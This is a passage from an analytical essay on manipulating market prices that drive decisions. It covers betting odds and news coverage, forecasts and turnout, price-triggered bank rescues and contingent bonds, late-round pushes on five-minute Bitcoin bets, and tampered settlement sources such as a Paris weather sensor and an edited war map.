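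Ibrahim and Zaki do not infer that anyone manipulated a price, or even that the price moves caused the coverage. A debate or a court ruling can both move a price and prompt journalists to cite it. The researchers found fewer citations of similar markets whose prices had not jumped that week, but this doesn't rule out news that affected one market more than the others. A deliberate price move with no news behind it might attract less coverage than the average jump. The cost estimates also leave out 57% of the contracts examined, because the effect of trading on their prices was unclear.

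Most of the data predates the main partnerships between betting platforms and news companies. CNN and CNBC announced theirs in December 2025, and the *Journal*'s publisher and Fox followed in 2026. If a broadcaster routinely displays live odds, a false price can reach viewers without a journalist choosing to quote it.

The price doesn't have to stay wrong for long, either, because an article may still show the wrong odds after the market recovers. Hall, who discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi, suggests that broadcasters show time-weighted average prices and avoid thinly traded markets. An eight-point spike lasting an hour would add only a third of a point to a 24-hour average. Avoiding thinly traded markets would help less, since journalists already quote mostly heavily traded ones.

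### Why high odds can help or hurt

High odds could help a candidate whose potential supporters are still deciding whether to back the campaign. Donors may prefer someone who can win, and voters may not want to waste their votes. Santa Clara University's *The Viability Trap* argues that low odds can deprive candidates of coverage and money before most voters have considered them. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Breen that the risk is probably greatest early in a primary, when several candidates compete to lead the same faction.

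High odds could also hurt, because supporters who think their candidate is safe may not bother to vote. The response function then slopes downward, with the true chance of winning falling as the published odds rise, whereas in the first case it slopes upward. A manipulator has to know which effect is stronger. If it is complacency, supporters of the favourite could help their candidate by buying the opponent's contracts to make the race look closer, and a large bet on their own candidate could do harm.

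### What forecasts did to turnout

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested complacency in a game with 1,171 people. In each of five rounds, players joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote, which they were told would raise their team's chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a forecast, set at random, of each team's vote share and chance of winning.

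In one experiment, people voted less when the result looked more certain. Odds 20 points away from even reduced voting by 3.4%, and odds 40 points away reduced it by 6.9%. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect. Another experiment suggests that this is because odds make a candidate's lead look larger. It gave people one of two statistically equivalent forecasts. Those who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected the candidate to get 56.5% on average, while those who read that the same candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%.

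Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. In the game, players on the leading team reacted no differently from those on the trailing team. Suppose 52,000 people plan to vote for one candidate and 48,000 for the other. If a forecast of 90% keeps 6.9% of both groups at home, the leader still gets 52% of the vote. If it keeps home 6.9% of the leader's supporters and none of the other candidate's, the leader still wins by 48,412 votes to 48,000. An effect of this size would change the result only if it were one-sided and the race were closer.

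Westwood and colleagues suspect that the effect was one-sided in 2016, when Hillary Clinton was the favourite, because the websites that published such forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences. That is plausible, but the game did not test it. Paying $1 to vote for a randomly assigned team is also very different from voting in a real election, where people may feel a duty to take part.

The psychologists Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that odds give people more extreme beliefs than forecast margins do. But across four studies with 854 people, the difference in intention to vote was not statistically significant. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers their estimate too imprecise to settle the question, but also doubts that such a small influence could have a large effect on behaviour.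 He concludes he doesn't know whether forecasts can swing an election. A reply to his post defends the game by pointing out that 93% of people in the team's own survey said they would vote, so asking about intentions leaves little room to find an effect.

Experiments in real elections have mostly found small effects on turnout. Hall describes one in Massachusetts, held before the rerun of a tied race for the state legislature. Telling some voters that the previous result had come down to a single vote barely changed turnout. In other large experiments, people who saw different poll results changed their minds about how close the race was but voted at nearly the same rate. But heavily publicised close polls before Swiss referendums seem to have raised turnout by a few percentage points.

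The largest effect was found in French overseas territories that used to vote after exit polls had been released. Westwood and colleagues cite a study that found turnout was 12 percentage points lower under this arrangement. Exit polls are much more conclusive than odds published weeks before an election, but betting continues on election day. Richard Warr, a finance professor, told Breen that live odds could change behaviour where some polling stations are still open.

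These experiments used polls and statistical forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about betting prices. Perez (2022) used betting odds from the 1896 presidential election and argues that expectations about the result influenced turnout in the states. The study used the odds to measure what people expected, so it does not show that a false price could have changed their behaviour.

### Officials, investors and losing candidates

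A forecast might have more influence through a few powerful people than through millions of voters. Shortly before the 2016 election, James Comey, then FBI director, told Congress that he was reopening the investigation into Clinton's emails. Westwood and colleagues note that he later said he felt a duty to do this because he was certain she would win. No single forecast was responsible for that belief, but the case shows how expecting a result can lead someone to act in a way that makes it less likely.

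Investors can react to a forecast within minutes. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders could see the partial counts too, so the forecast may not have caused all of the movement.

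Odds can also affect whether people trust the result. During the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, online influencers accused officials of cheating, citing odds that had favoured the Republican Spencer Pratt for second place. In a survey reported in Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting*, over a third of likely voters said that a result contradicting the betting odds would make them trust the election less. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a manipulated price could reduce trust in an election even if it changed no votes.

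In 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the US, tried to stop Kalshi from offering contracts on control of Congress, partly because the odds might affect fundraising and turnout. An appeals court refused to block the contracts while the case continued, because the agency had too little concrete evidence of harm. According to Breen, the court said that evidence of campaigns encouraging supporters to buy contracts could change its analysis. The Free Democrats' email asked supporters to do this, though in another country and a much smaller market.

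## Bank rescues and interest rates tied to market prices

A government could promise to rescue a bank whenever its share price falls below a set level. Traders would then have to account for a possible rescue when pricing the shares. Some rules of this kind leave no correct price, while others leave two, and a manipulator can try to push the market from one to the other.

### A rescue that cancels itself

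Suppose a bank's shares are worth $80 without government help and $100 with it, and the government helps if the price falls below $90. If traders expect a rescue, they bid the price up to $100, so the government doesn't help and the shares are worth only $80. If traders expect no rescue, the price falls to $80, so the government helps and the shares are worth $100. No price is self-consistent, meaning that it remains correct after the government reacts to it.

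Replacing the rule with an official's judgement doesn't remove the problem. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies an official who uses a bank's share price to work out how weak the bank is. For example, the official might want to rescue only banks whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $90. A price of $100 could then belong to a weak bank that traders expect to be rescued or to a healthy bank worth $100 without help. If the official treated the two banks alike, their prices would differ by $20, so the official could tell which one to rescue. But if traders expect the official to rescue only the weak bank, both prices are $100.

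Bond and colleagues prove that an official with no other information faces this circular problem for a whole range of banks, so no consistent prices exist. They suggest that in practice dealers might stop quoting prices because they would expect to lose money. There is some evidence that hopes of a rescue make prices a less clear guide to a bank's health. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which the debt of weaker banks rose in price after examiners gave them unexpectedly poor ratings.

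A company's board faces the same problem. A middling share price may mean that the chief executive is adequate, or that traders expect the board to dismiss a bad one. Hanson's conditional markets would separate the two possibilities by giving one share price if the chief executive is dismissed and another if the chief executive stays. However, those prices would be subject to decision selection bias.

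### What officials need to know for themselves

The weak bank and the healthy bank that share a price differ in underlying value by $20, the amount the rescue adds. The price therefore leaves two possible values, and an official whose own estimate is always off by less than $10 can tell which is correct. Bond and colleagues conclude that market prices cannot replace bank examinations, because officials need the examinations to interpret the prices.

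If the official's error is only slightly below $10, unnecessary rescues can still become self-sustaining. Traders who expect them raise the prices of banks just above the cutoff, which makes those banks look more like weak ones, so the official rescues some of them. Publishing the official's estimate would prevent this, but banks might then be less open with examiners. Publication doesn't help when the error is above $10.

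Bond and colleagues also propose a prediction market in which a contract pays $1 if the official intervenes. A share price of $100 then indicates a weak bank if the contract trades near $1, and a healthy bank if it trades near zero. In their model, this works no matter how little the official knows.

Committing to a gradual rule would at least produce a consistent price. Suppose the chance of a rescue rises steadily from zero at a share price of $100 to certainty at $80. The weak bank's shares then trade at $90 because the government rescues it half the time, although it wanted to rescue it every time. Bond and colleagues prove that any workable rule using only the share price departs from the government's preferred policy over a range of bank values at least as wide as the value of the rescue.

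All of this assumes that traders already know the bank's condition. A trader who discovers bad news about a bank gains from selling its shares only if the price later falls, and a rescue may prevent that. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) examines how the prospect of intervention affects prices when the government also learns from them.

### Central banks that follow the forecasters

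A central bank could use private inflation forecasts in the same way, taking them from professional forecasters or from asset prices. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that if the bank strictly targets such forecasts, there is typically no rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's forecasts are correct given how the bank responds to them.

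Suppose inflation is heading for 4%, the target is 2%, and the central bank looks only at private forecasts. If forecasters trust the bank to hit its target, they predict 2%. The bank then sees no reason to raise interest rates, and inflation reaches 4%. A forecast of 2% cannot be correct, because the bank acts only when forecasts miss the target.

A proportional response gets closer. If the bank lowers inflation by 3 points for every point by which forecasts exceed the target, a forecast of 2.5% is consistent, because the bank takes 1.5 points off the 4%. If it lowers inflation by 19 points for every point, the consistent forecast is 2.1%, but a 0.1-point error in the forecasts would then move inflation by 1.9 points. Bernanke and Woodford warn that policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties, and that broader forecast-based rules are prone to several equilibria.

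They accept that private forecasts may contain useful information, but conclude that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy. Several central banks make their own projections. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford lists the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand, whose projections take into account how each bank intends to set interest rates.

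### Bonds that turn into shares

Contingent convertible bonds are debts that turn into shares when a bank gets into trouble. The conversion reduces what the bank owes at a time when it would struggle to raise money. After the 2008 financial crisis, many economists proposed using the bank's share price as the trigger for conversion, since it reacts faster than the bank's accounts.

Suppose a bank has 100 million shares, owes $400 million on such bonds, and has $1.6 billion left after all its other debts. The bonds convert into 100 million new shares if the share price falls below $10. If they don't convert, the shareholders keep $1.2 billion, or $12 a share. If they do, the $1.6 billion is split among 200 million shares, or $8 each.

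The shares are worth $12 if the bonds don't convert and $8 if they do. Both prices are self-consistent, because the bonds convert at $8 but not at $12. A seller who pushes the price below $10 triggers the conversion, which reduces the shares' value to $8.

In the MetaDAO example, the consultant had to overpay for tokens, and opponents could profit by selling to the consultant. Here, the manipulative trade can itself make money. A trader who sells 10 million borrowed shares at an average of $11 gains $30 million if the bonds convert and loses $10 million if the price returns to $12. Bondholders also gain from the conversion itself, which turns a $400 million debt into shares worth $800 million. A time-weighted average gives shareholders time to respond, but it doesn't help if traders come to expect conversion and the price stays at $8.

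The shareholders can fight back at a profit by buying shares at $10, which are worth $12 if the bonds don't convert. But each buyer needs to believe that enough others will buy.

Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that such bonds have a single consistent share price only if nobody expects conversion to transfer value between shareholders and bondholders. In the example, this means the $400 million of bonds would have to convert into 40 million shares, which are worth $400 million at the trigger price. With $1.6 billion left after other debts, each share would be worth $11.43 after conversion. That is above the trigger, so $12 is the only consistent price. The drawback is that conversion no longer punishes anyone for taking too much risk.

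Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) later found an error that invalidates Sundaresan and Wang's main theorem. In their own model, a single consistent price can exist even when conversion penalises shareholders. The two-price example shows what can go wrong in a single round of trading, but it doesn't prove that every bond of this kind has the problem.

A trigger can also defeat itself if conversion helps shareholders, as it can when the bank cancels the bonds instead of turning them into shares. With $1.3 billion left after other debts, the bank's shares would be worth $9 if the bonds remained and $13 if it cancelled them. Under a $10 trigger, a price of $9 would cause the bank to cancel the bonds, making the shares worth $13, but at a price of $13 the bonds would remain and the shares would be worth only $9. Davis and Prescott, in *Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent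 Capital Conversion*, cite a finding that over half of the contingent capital bonds issued in 2013 involved such a write-down, though none of them used a share-price trigger.

Another option is to base the trigger on the combined value of the shares and the bonds, which is $1.6 billion in the first example whether or not the bonds convert. Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, points out two weaknesses. Bank debt trades much less than shares do, so its price is less reliable. Conversion is also meant to make the bank healthier, and if it does, the combined value jumps too.

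### Laboratory tests of the trigger

In *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) tested these predictions on 424 students in 34 sessions. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to trade an asset with a basic value between $2 and $8. Six saw this value and four saw a figure 60 cents lower, which was what the asset was worth to them. Nobody knew which group they were in. Conversion was the right decision if the basic value was below $5, and it either raised or lowered the asset's value by $2.

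In some sessions, conversion happened automatically if the median price was below $5. In others, three students acting as officials saw the median price and each decided whether to convert, and the computer randomly picked one of their decisions to carry out. Most mistakes happened when the basic value was close to $5.

| Who decided, and what conversion did to the asset's value | Wrong decisions, basic value $4.40–$4.99 | Wrong decisions, basic value $5.00–$5.59 |
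|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger, raised it | 58% | about 8% |
| Automatic trigger, lowered it | 0% | 67% |
| Officials, raised it | 34% | 50% |
| Officials, lowered it | at least 7% | 45% |

The automatic trigger failed in the cases the theory predicted. When conversion raised the asset's value, traders often bid the price above $5, which prevented conversions that should have happened. They often sold below $5 when conversion lowered the value, causing conversions that should not have happened.

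When conversion lowered the asset's value, the officials did worse than the theory predicts. Traders should have priced in either the whole $2 loss or none of it, which would have made the two cases easy to distinguish. Instead, they often priced in part of it, and the officials mistook the resulting prices for signs of a weak bank.

Some of these errors may have come from the experiment's design. If the basic value was $5.40, four of the ten traders saw $4.80 and couldn't be sure whether the value was above or below the trigger. Davis and colleagues also left out the bonds, so nobody had an outside stake in forcing a conversion. The results therefore show how often such a trigger misfires without a manipulator, but not how much damage a manipulator could do.

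Adding a prediction market on the officials' decision made prices more accurate but didn't fix the worst errors. When the basic value was between $5.00 and $5.59, a contract paying $1 on conversion traded at an average of 52 cents when conversion raised the asset's value and 62 cents when conversion lowered it, so the officials learned almost nothing from those prices. Bond and colleagues' proof assumes that traders know what the official will do, but here the traders were guessing.

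Davis and Prescott later ran 12 more sessions. In some, the officials had a 50% chance of learning the basic value. When conversion raised the asset's value, having this chance made the officials' decisions worse in rounds where they didn't learn the basic value. Traders had probably priced in a conversion because the officials might know it was needed, so uninformed officials could learn less from the price. These worse decisions reduce the benefit of giving officials their own information only some of the time.

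In other sessions, officials paid a penalty for converting when they shouldn't have. When conversion lowered the asset's value, these officials made about two thirds fewer needless conversions just above $5 than the automatic trigger did. When conversion raised the value, the automatic trigger was more accurate. The published version of the study, Davis and Prescott (2017), reports that this remained true when officials could delay their decision.

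### Selling shares to stop an investment

A short seller, who sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, can also reduce a company's value by driving down its share price, even if no formal rule ties decisions to that price. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, show that someone with no information can profit by selling a company's shares if the share price influences the company's investment decisions.

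Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 without a new project. With the project, they are worth $130 if it is good and $90 if it is bad. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is $110. The managers plan to go ahead unless heavy selling suggests that traders have bad news. A short seller who knows nothing about the project sells some shares at $105 and keeps selling until the managers cancel the project. The shares are now worth $100, so the seller makes $5 on each of the early sales. The company has lost a project worth an average of $10 a share.

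The trick doesn't work in reverse. A buyer who has no information might have to pay $115, because other traders would suspect the buyer had good news. If the managers then went ahead, the shares would be worth only $110 on average.

Large shareholders might accept a trading loss to keep the price up, because someone with 10 million shares loses $100 million on average if the company cancels the project. The managers can also protect the company by investigating the project themselves before they cancel it in response to a low price.

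Goldstein and Guembel see their result as a justification for restricting short sales. US regulators temporarily banned short sales of financial companies' shares in September 2008, partly because they feared that manipulators could do lasting damage. Gao, Jiang and Lu's *Manipulation, Panic Runs, and the Short Selling Ban* summarises the case against such bans, which is that short selling allows negative opinions to affect the price. In a decision market like MetaDAO's, a ban would also remove some of the people who could stop an overpriced proposal. A ban makes more sense where a falling price can itself cause harm.

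### Accounts, payments and judgement

A trigger based on a bank's accounts is much harder for traders to influence, but accounts can be out of date. Since the early 1990s, US law has required supervisors to restrict banks whose capital falls below certain ratios. Washington Mutual still counted as well capitalised under these rules when it failed in September 2008. Prescott calculates that the deposit insurer's losses on the other banks that failed in the crisis came to almost 24% of their assets. Managers can also sometimes manipulate accounts, so this kind of trigger gives the bank itself more room to game the decision.

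*Contingent Capital After the Flood* (Kyle 2017) proposes a trigger based mainly on promised payments. When the bonds come due, their holders can agree to renew them. Refusing starts a process that may convert the bonds into shares. Traders can't start this process just by pushing down the share price, although Kyle allows for additional triggers based on prices or accounting figures. Bondholders would still have a strong incentive to refuse if conversion doubled their money, as in the earlier example.

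Officials with discretion can ignore a suspicious price, but they may wait too long. In the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover. An automatic trigger would prevent such delays, which is a large part of its appeal.

Davis and Prescott reported in 2015 that every existing bond of this kind used an accounting ratio rather than a share price as its trigger, and that no bank had yet reached one. In March 2023, Swiss regulators ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of such bonds during its rescue by UBS, even though the bank's capital ratio was still above the accounting trigger. The regulators relied on a separate clause about government support.

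## Five-minute Bitcoin bets and the price that settles them

The evidence on share-price triggers comes from theory and the laboratory, but bets on the price of Bitcoin provide thousands of real cases. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute round at or above its starting price. A matching contract pays $1 if Bitcoin ends lower, and a new round starts every five minutes. By mid-March, *Betting on 5-minute swings on Bitcoin price are the hot new thing* (Garcia, 2026) was describing five- and fifteen-minute Bitcoin bets as a new trend. Chainlink provides the oracle for these bets, and Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* puts trading in five- and fifteen-minute crypto markets at over $7 billion.

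Although these bets trigger no policy, they work much like a rule that triggers one based on a market price. The Bitcoin price at a known moment triggers a fixed payment, and anyone who holds the contract has a stake in that price apart from any bitcoin they own or trade.

### How a Bitcoin purchase can win the bet

Until August 2026, the oracle supplied one price at the start of each round and one at the end. A large purchase on Binance, the biggest exchange, moves the oracle's price even though the oracle combines prices from many exchanges, because traders quickly close any gap between them. A small push can be enough to change the result, since half of all rounds end within 0.066% of where they started, or about $46 if Bitcoin costs $70,000.

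Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left, and a trader holds 10,000 "up" contracts bought for 20 cents each. The trader buys $1.7 million of Bitcoin and sells it just after the round ends, losing $1,700 on fees and worse prices. If the purchase lifts Bitcoin above its starting price, the contracts pay $10,000 and the trader makes $6,300. If it doesn't, the trader loses $3,700. The plan makes money on average if it works more than 37% of the time.

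As Hanson would expect, other traders can profit by selling Bitcoin to the manipulator. But a correction that comes a few seconds after the round ends is too late to change who gets paid.

### The last ten seconds

In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for such pushes in Binance's trading records. They compared the first eight weeks of the five-minute contract with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket launched any of its oracle-settled Bitcoin bets. Their main measure was net order flow, the gap between the value of buy orders and sell orders. After the five-minute contract launched, net order flow in the last ten seconds of a round, relative to earlier in the round, was about 50% higher than in 2025. Price moves in those seconds were 15% larger.

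The burst of orders was largest in rounds where pushing the price could decide the bet. In about 6% of rounds, the "up" contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left, so the outcome was still uncertain. The increase in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these rounds as in the others.

Late news is an unlikely explanation, because there is no reason to expect more news in the last ten seconds of a five-minute round, or in rounds where a bet is undecided. The effect of news on the price should also last, but about a quarter of the final move in the undecided rounds reversed within ten seconds, compared with about a tenth in the others. There was no such reversal before the launch. But most of the movement did not reverse, so some of the late trading may have been ordinary.

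### When a near-certain bet loses

To find the rounds most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds by its typical level earlier in the same round. They classed the top tenth, 1,613 rounds, as manipulated. In these rounds, net flow in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million, compared with about $18,000 in a typical ten seconds earlier. Such rounds were more common overnight and at weekends, when less money is needed to move the price.

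With ten seconds left in some of these rounds, traders gave one side a 90% to 100% chance of winning. That side lost 34% of the time when the push was against it, compared with 1% in normal rounds. When traders gave the underdog a 10% to 30% chance, it won about 54% of the time if the push was in its favor. At that rate, the trader with 10,000 contracts would expect to make about $1,700.

The gap between 34% and 1% probably overstates the effect of manipulation. A large burst of buying moves the price whatever the buyer's motive, and the normal rounds are by definition those without an unusually large burst. The "manipulated" label is also applied to the top tenth of any sample, so some rounds would receive it even if nobody had manipulated the price. The case for manipulation therefore also depends on other evidence, such as the timing and the reversals.

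Some of the late buyers could have been hedging, but hedging fits the evidence poorly. Market makers earn money by standing ready to buy and sell the contracts. One who has sold "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. A small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of a contract that is almost certain to win, so there was little to hedge in the rounds with the most surprising upsets. The timing doesn't fit either, because in rounds with an upward push, market makers' exposure grew steadily while net buying of Bitcoin stayed close to zero until the final minute.

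The amounts are the most convincing evidence against hedging. As a group, the market makers had sold about 1,350 more "up" contracts than they had bought, so they stood to lose about $1,350, far too little to require $1.7 million of Bitcoin as a hedge.

### Identifying manipulators by their profits

Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profits of all 243,155 wallets that traded the contract. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated rounds and made at least $2,000 in them overall. The 821 wallets they labelled gained $8.2 million in the manipulated rounds and roughly broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million in the manipulated rounds.

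Choosing wallets by their profits guarantees that the group made money and that everyone else lost about the same amount, because each gain in this market is another trader's loss. Some owners of the 821 wallets may have been lucky, or quick to notice someone else pushing the price. The group broke even in normal rounds, but that doesn't rule out luck, since lucky gamblers chosen in the same way would show the same pattern. The Binance records also don't identify the buyers, so nobody has shown that the owners of these wallets bought the Bitcoin.

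Before fees and the cost of trading Bitcoin, the profits are about $5,100 per manipulated round, so a loss of more than 0.3% on $1.7 million of Bitcoin would erase them.

Ordinary traders can lose even if they never trade with a manipulator. In a theoretical model by Dai and colleagues, Bitcoin dealers suspect that a late purchase is an attempt to push up the price, so they raise their prices less in response. Genuine late buying is then less likely to lift the price enough for an "up" contract that is slightly behind to pay out. In their example, a contract that costs 50 cents pays out only 47% of the time. Unlike in Hanson and Oprea's model, the final price also becomes less informative, because the manipulator's trade replaces informed trading just before the end and nobody has time to respond.

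### Settling on a one-minute average

Polymarket changed the rule on 7 August 2026, about three weeks after Bloomberg reported on an early version of the study. It replaced the single prices with time-weighted averages, taken over 30 seconds at first and over 60 seconds from 14 August. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days from 14 August. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the favourite lost. The favourite's chance is the market's estimate 10 seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before under the new one.

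| Favourite's chance | Old rule, push against it | Old rule, normal rounds | New rule, push against it | New rule, normal rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70% | 58.8% | 32.2% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Late pushes became smaller and stopped helping the underdog. Excess order flow in the last ten seconds fell from 30% in 2025 to 13%, and it no longer moved the price or concentrated in undecided rounds.

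The profits fell even more sharply. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets met the test for manipulators and made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds. In the 79 days from 14 August, the same wallets made $8,000 in such rounds, and only 323 of them traded. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because people chosen for exceptional past profits tend to do worse later even if nothing changes. Following the wallets identified in the spring into the early summer, when the old rule still applied, would help to show how much of the drop would have happened without the change.

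Another result suggests that luck was not the main reason. Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their purchases over the whole minute, so Dai and colleagues also applied their test to the rounds with the most one-sided trading in that minute. It picked out 184 wallets with gains of $1.1 million, far less than the earlier $7.4 million, though trading volume per round had also fallen by over a third. These wallets made even more in normal rounds, so they probably belonged to generally successful traders. About the same amount of money changed hands in both kinds of round, further evidence that manipulators had not simply switched to longer pushes.

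### Making the bet last longer

A longer round gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so a push of a given size is less likely to decide the bet. In a sample from March and April 2026, the typical move was 0.108% over fifteen minutes and 0.058% over five.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same oracle and had been trading since October 2025. Before the five-minute contract launched, the fifteen-minute contract raised order flow in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, with no sign of a price reversal. Undecided rounds had 27% more late order flow than decided ones, but prices did not clearly reverse more.

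However, the fifteen-minute contract may not have stayed safe. Every third five-minute round ends at the same moment as a fifteen-minute one. Dai and colleagues found that, after February, the late increase in order flow at these shared endings was about three times as large when only the fifteen-minute bet was undecided as when neither was, and prices also reversed more sharply. Traders may have learned the trick on the shorter contract and then used it on the longer one. Close finishes are rarer in longer rounds, but pushing the price is still worth trying when one occurs.

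### When the prize is worth a longer push

A policy that depends on a price at one moment has the same weakness as the original contract, because a manipulator can save all their money for that moment. If the policy uses an average price instead, they have to keep the price up for longer. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research that found the cost of manipulation rises roughly in proportion to the averaging period.

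In the earlier example, a ten-second push cost $1,700. A push lasting the full minute would cost about $10,200, which is more than the 10,000 contracts could pay. Someone with 100,000 contracts could still profit, but traders exchanged only about 105,000 contracts in a typical round, so few people could build a position that large. The one-minute average may have worked largely because the potential payouts were small.

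The outside stake in a policy decision can be much larger. At $10,200 a minute, someone who stood to gain $1 million from the decision could afford to hold up the price for about 98 minutes. A one-minute average would hardly deter them, but a one-day average would, because holding up the price for that long would cost $14.7 million. Averaging fails if the prize, multiplied by how much the push raises the chance of winning it, exceeds the cost of the push. The averaging period should therefore depend on the most anyone could gain from the decision and on the cost of moving that particular market.

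Even a price averaged over a long period can be cheap to manipulate if nobody trades against the manipulator, as the lasting effects of the random price pushes on Manifold suggest. Refunds after a failed attempt, like those in MetaDAO's markets, lower the expected cost further.

People can also gain more by moving a price when several payments depend on it. In 11 rounds, the five- and fifteen-minute bets ended at the same time and both were still undecided near the end. The late increase in order flow in these rounds was about 48 times as large as in an ordinary round. The sample is very small, but the result fits the idea that people try harder to move the price when they can win two bets at once. A government that tied several bank rescues to one market index would create a similar incentive.

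Dai and colleagues also suggest ending rounds at random times, taxing Bitcoin trades made just before settlement and limiting how many contracts each person can hold. A limit on holdings would reduce how much a manipulator could win on Polymarket, unless people evaded it by using several wallets. It would do less to protect a policy decision, because it wouldn't reduce what a bank's owners or a contractor could gain from the decision itself.

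## Tampered sensors, threatened reporters and disputed rulings

Someone who buys Bitcoin to win a bet on its price moves the real price. But many other bets settle on a sensor reading, a map, a news report or a vote, which people can falsify without changing the event itself. A trader can then predict the event correctly and still lose. The clearest cases are bets on Polymarket, though none of them triggered a policy.

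### Five degrees in twelve minutes

Until April 2026, Polymarket settled its bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April the station recorded 18.8°C in the late afternoon, and then its readings began to fall. In the evening they jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The station had recorded a similar jump, of about 4°C, on the evening of 6 April.

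Before the second jump, traders were almost certain that 18°C would be the day's high. One trader bet $119 against it and made a profit of $21,398, while anyone who had bet on 18°C lost their whole stake despite being right about the weather. According to an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps cited in Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and no other station in the area recorded the jump. The trader later deleted the account.

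Another trader won nearly $14,000 on 6 April by betting on a high of 21°C. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* puts the stake at $735, while MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging* puts it at less than $30, at odds of 0.2%. The lower figure fits those odds, since $28 would buy 14,000 contracts at 0.2 cents each.

France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It based the complaint on physical findings at one of its instruments as well as the readings, which makes an accidental fault less likely. Gamblers online guessed the culprit had used a hairdryer or a lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would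 be enough.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. News organisations have reported no arrest, and the winning bets alone don't prove who touched the sensor. In July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website for promoting illegal gambling. It also said in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) that the weather case had revealed a lack of identity checks on the platform's users. Polymarket challenged the block in August (Dawson, *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator’s blocking action*, 2026).

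Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that volunteers from Infoclimat, a French climate association, flagged the first spike to Météo-France. Polymarket was still using the same station nine days later. On 19 April it switched to one at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. The bets no longer relied on a compromised instrument, but they still depended on a single one.

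The choice of measure also made tampering easy. A single false reading can distort a daily maximum, whereas an extra 5°C for 12 minutes would raise a 24-hour average by only 0.04°C. A bet on the maximum could still have used the middle value from three stations. The spike at one station would then not have affected the result, and a cheat would have had to heat two sensors at once.

### A town captured on the map

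In November 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The outcome depended on an online map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. On 15 November somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance into the town, the technology news site 404 Media reported. Bets on a capture paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

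Russia had not taken the town. Ukranews puts the total bets at $1.3 million and the largest possible profit at 33,000%, which implies that some winners paid about a third of a cent for a contract worth $1. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports that ISW confirmed the edit was unauthorised but dated it to the night of 15–16 November. Responsible Statecraft reports that an ISW staff member apparently made the edit. None of these reports shows that whoever made it had placed a bet.

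The payout may still have followed the contract's wording. The market tracker Struct preserved the rules of a similar contract with a later deadline. Under those rules, a key road intersection counted as captured if any part of it was shaded red on the map, even if control was later lost. Such rules make sense if the town really changes hands twice, but they also allow a false edit to decide the bet if it lasts until someone settles it.

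Another Myrnohrad contract named a second map, to be used only if ISW's was unavailable. This protected traders if ISW's website failed, but not if its map was online and false. Requiring both maps to agree would have been safer, but it would have delayed some correct payouts because mapmakers often disagree about where a front line is.

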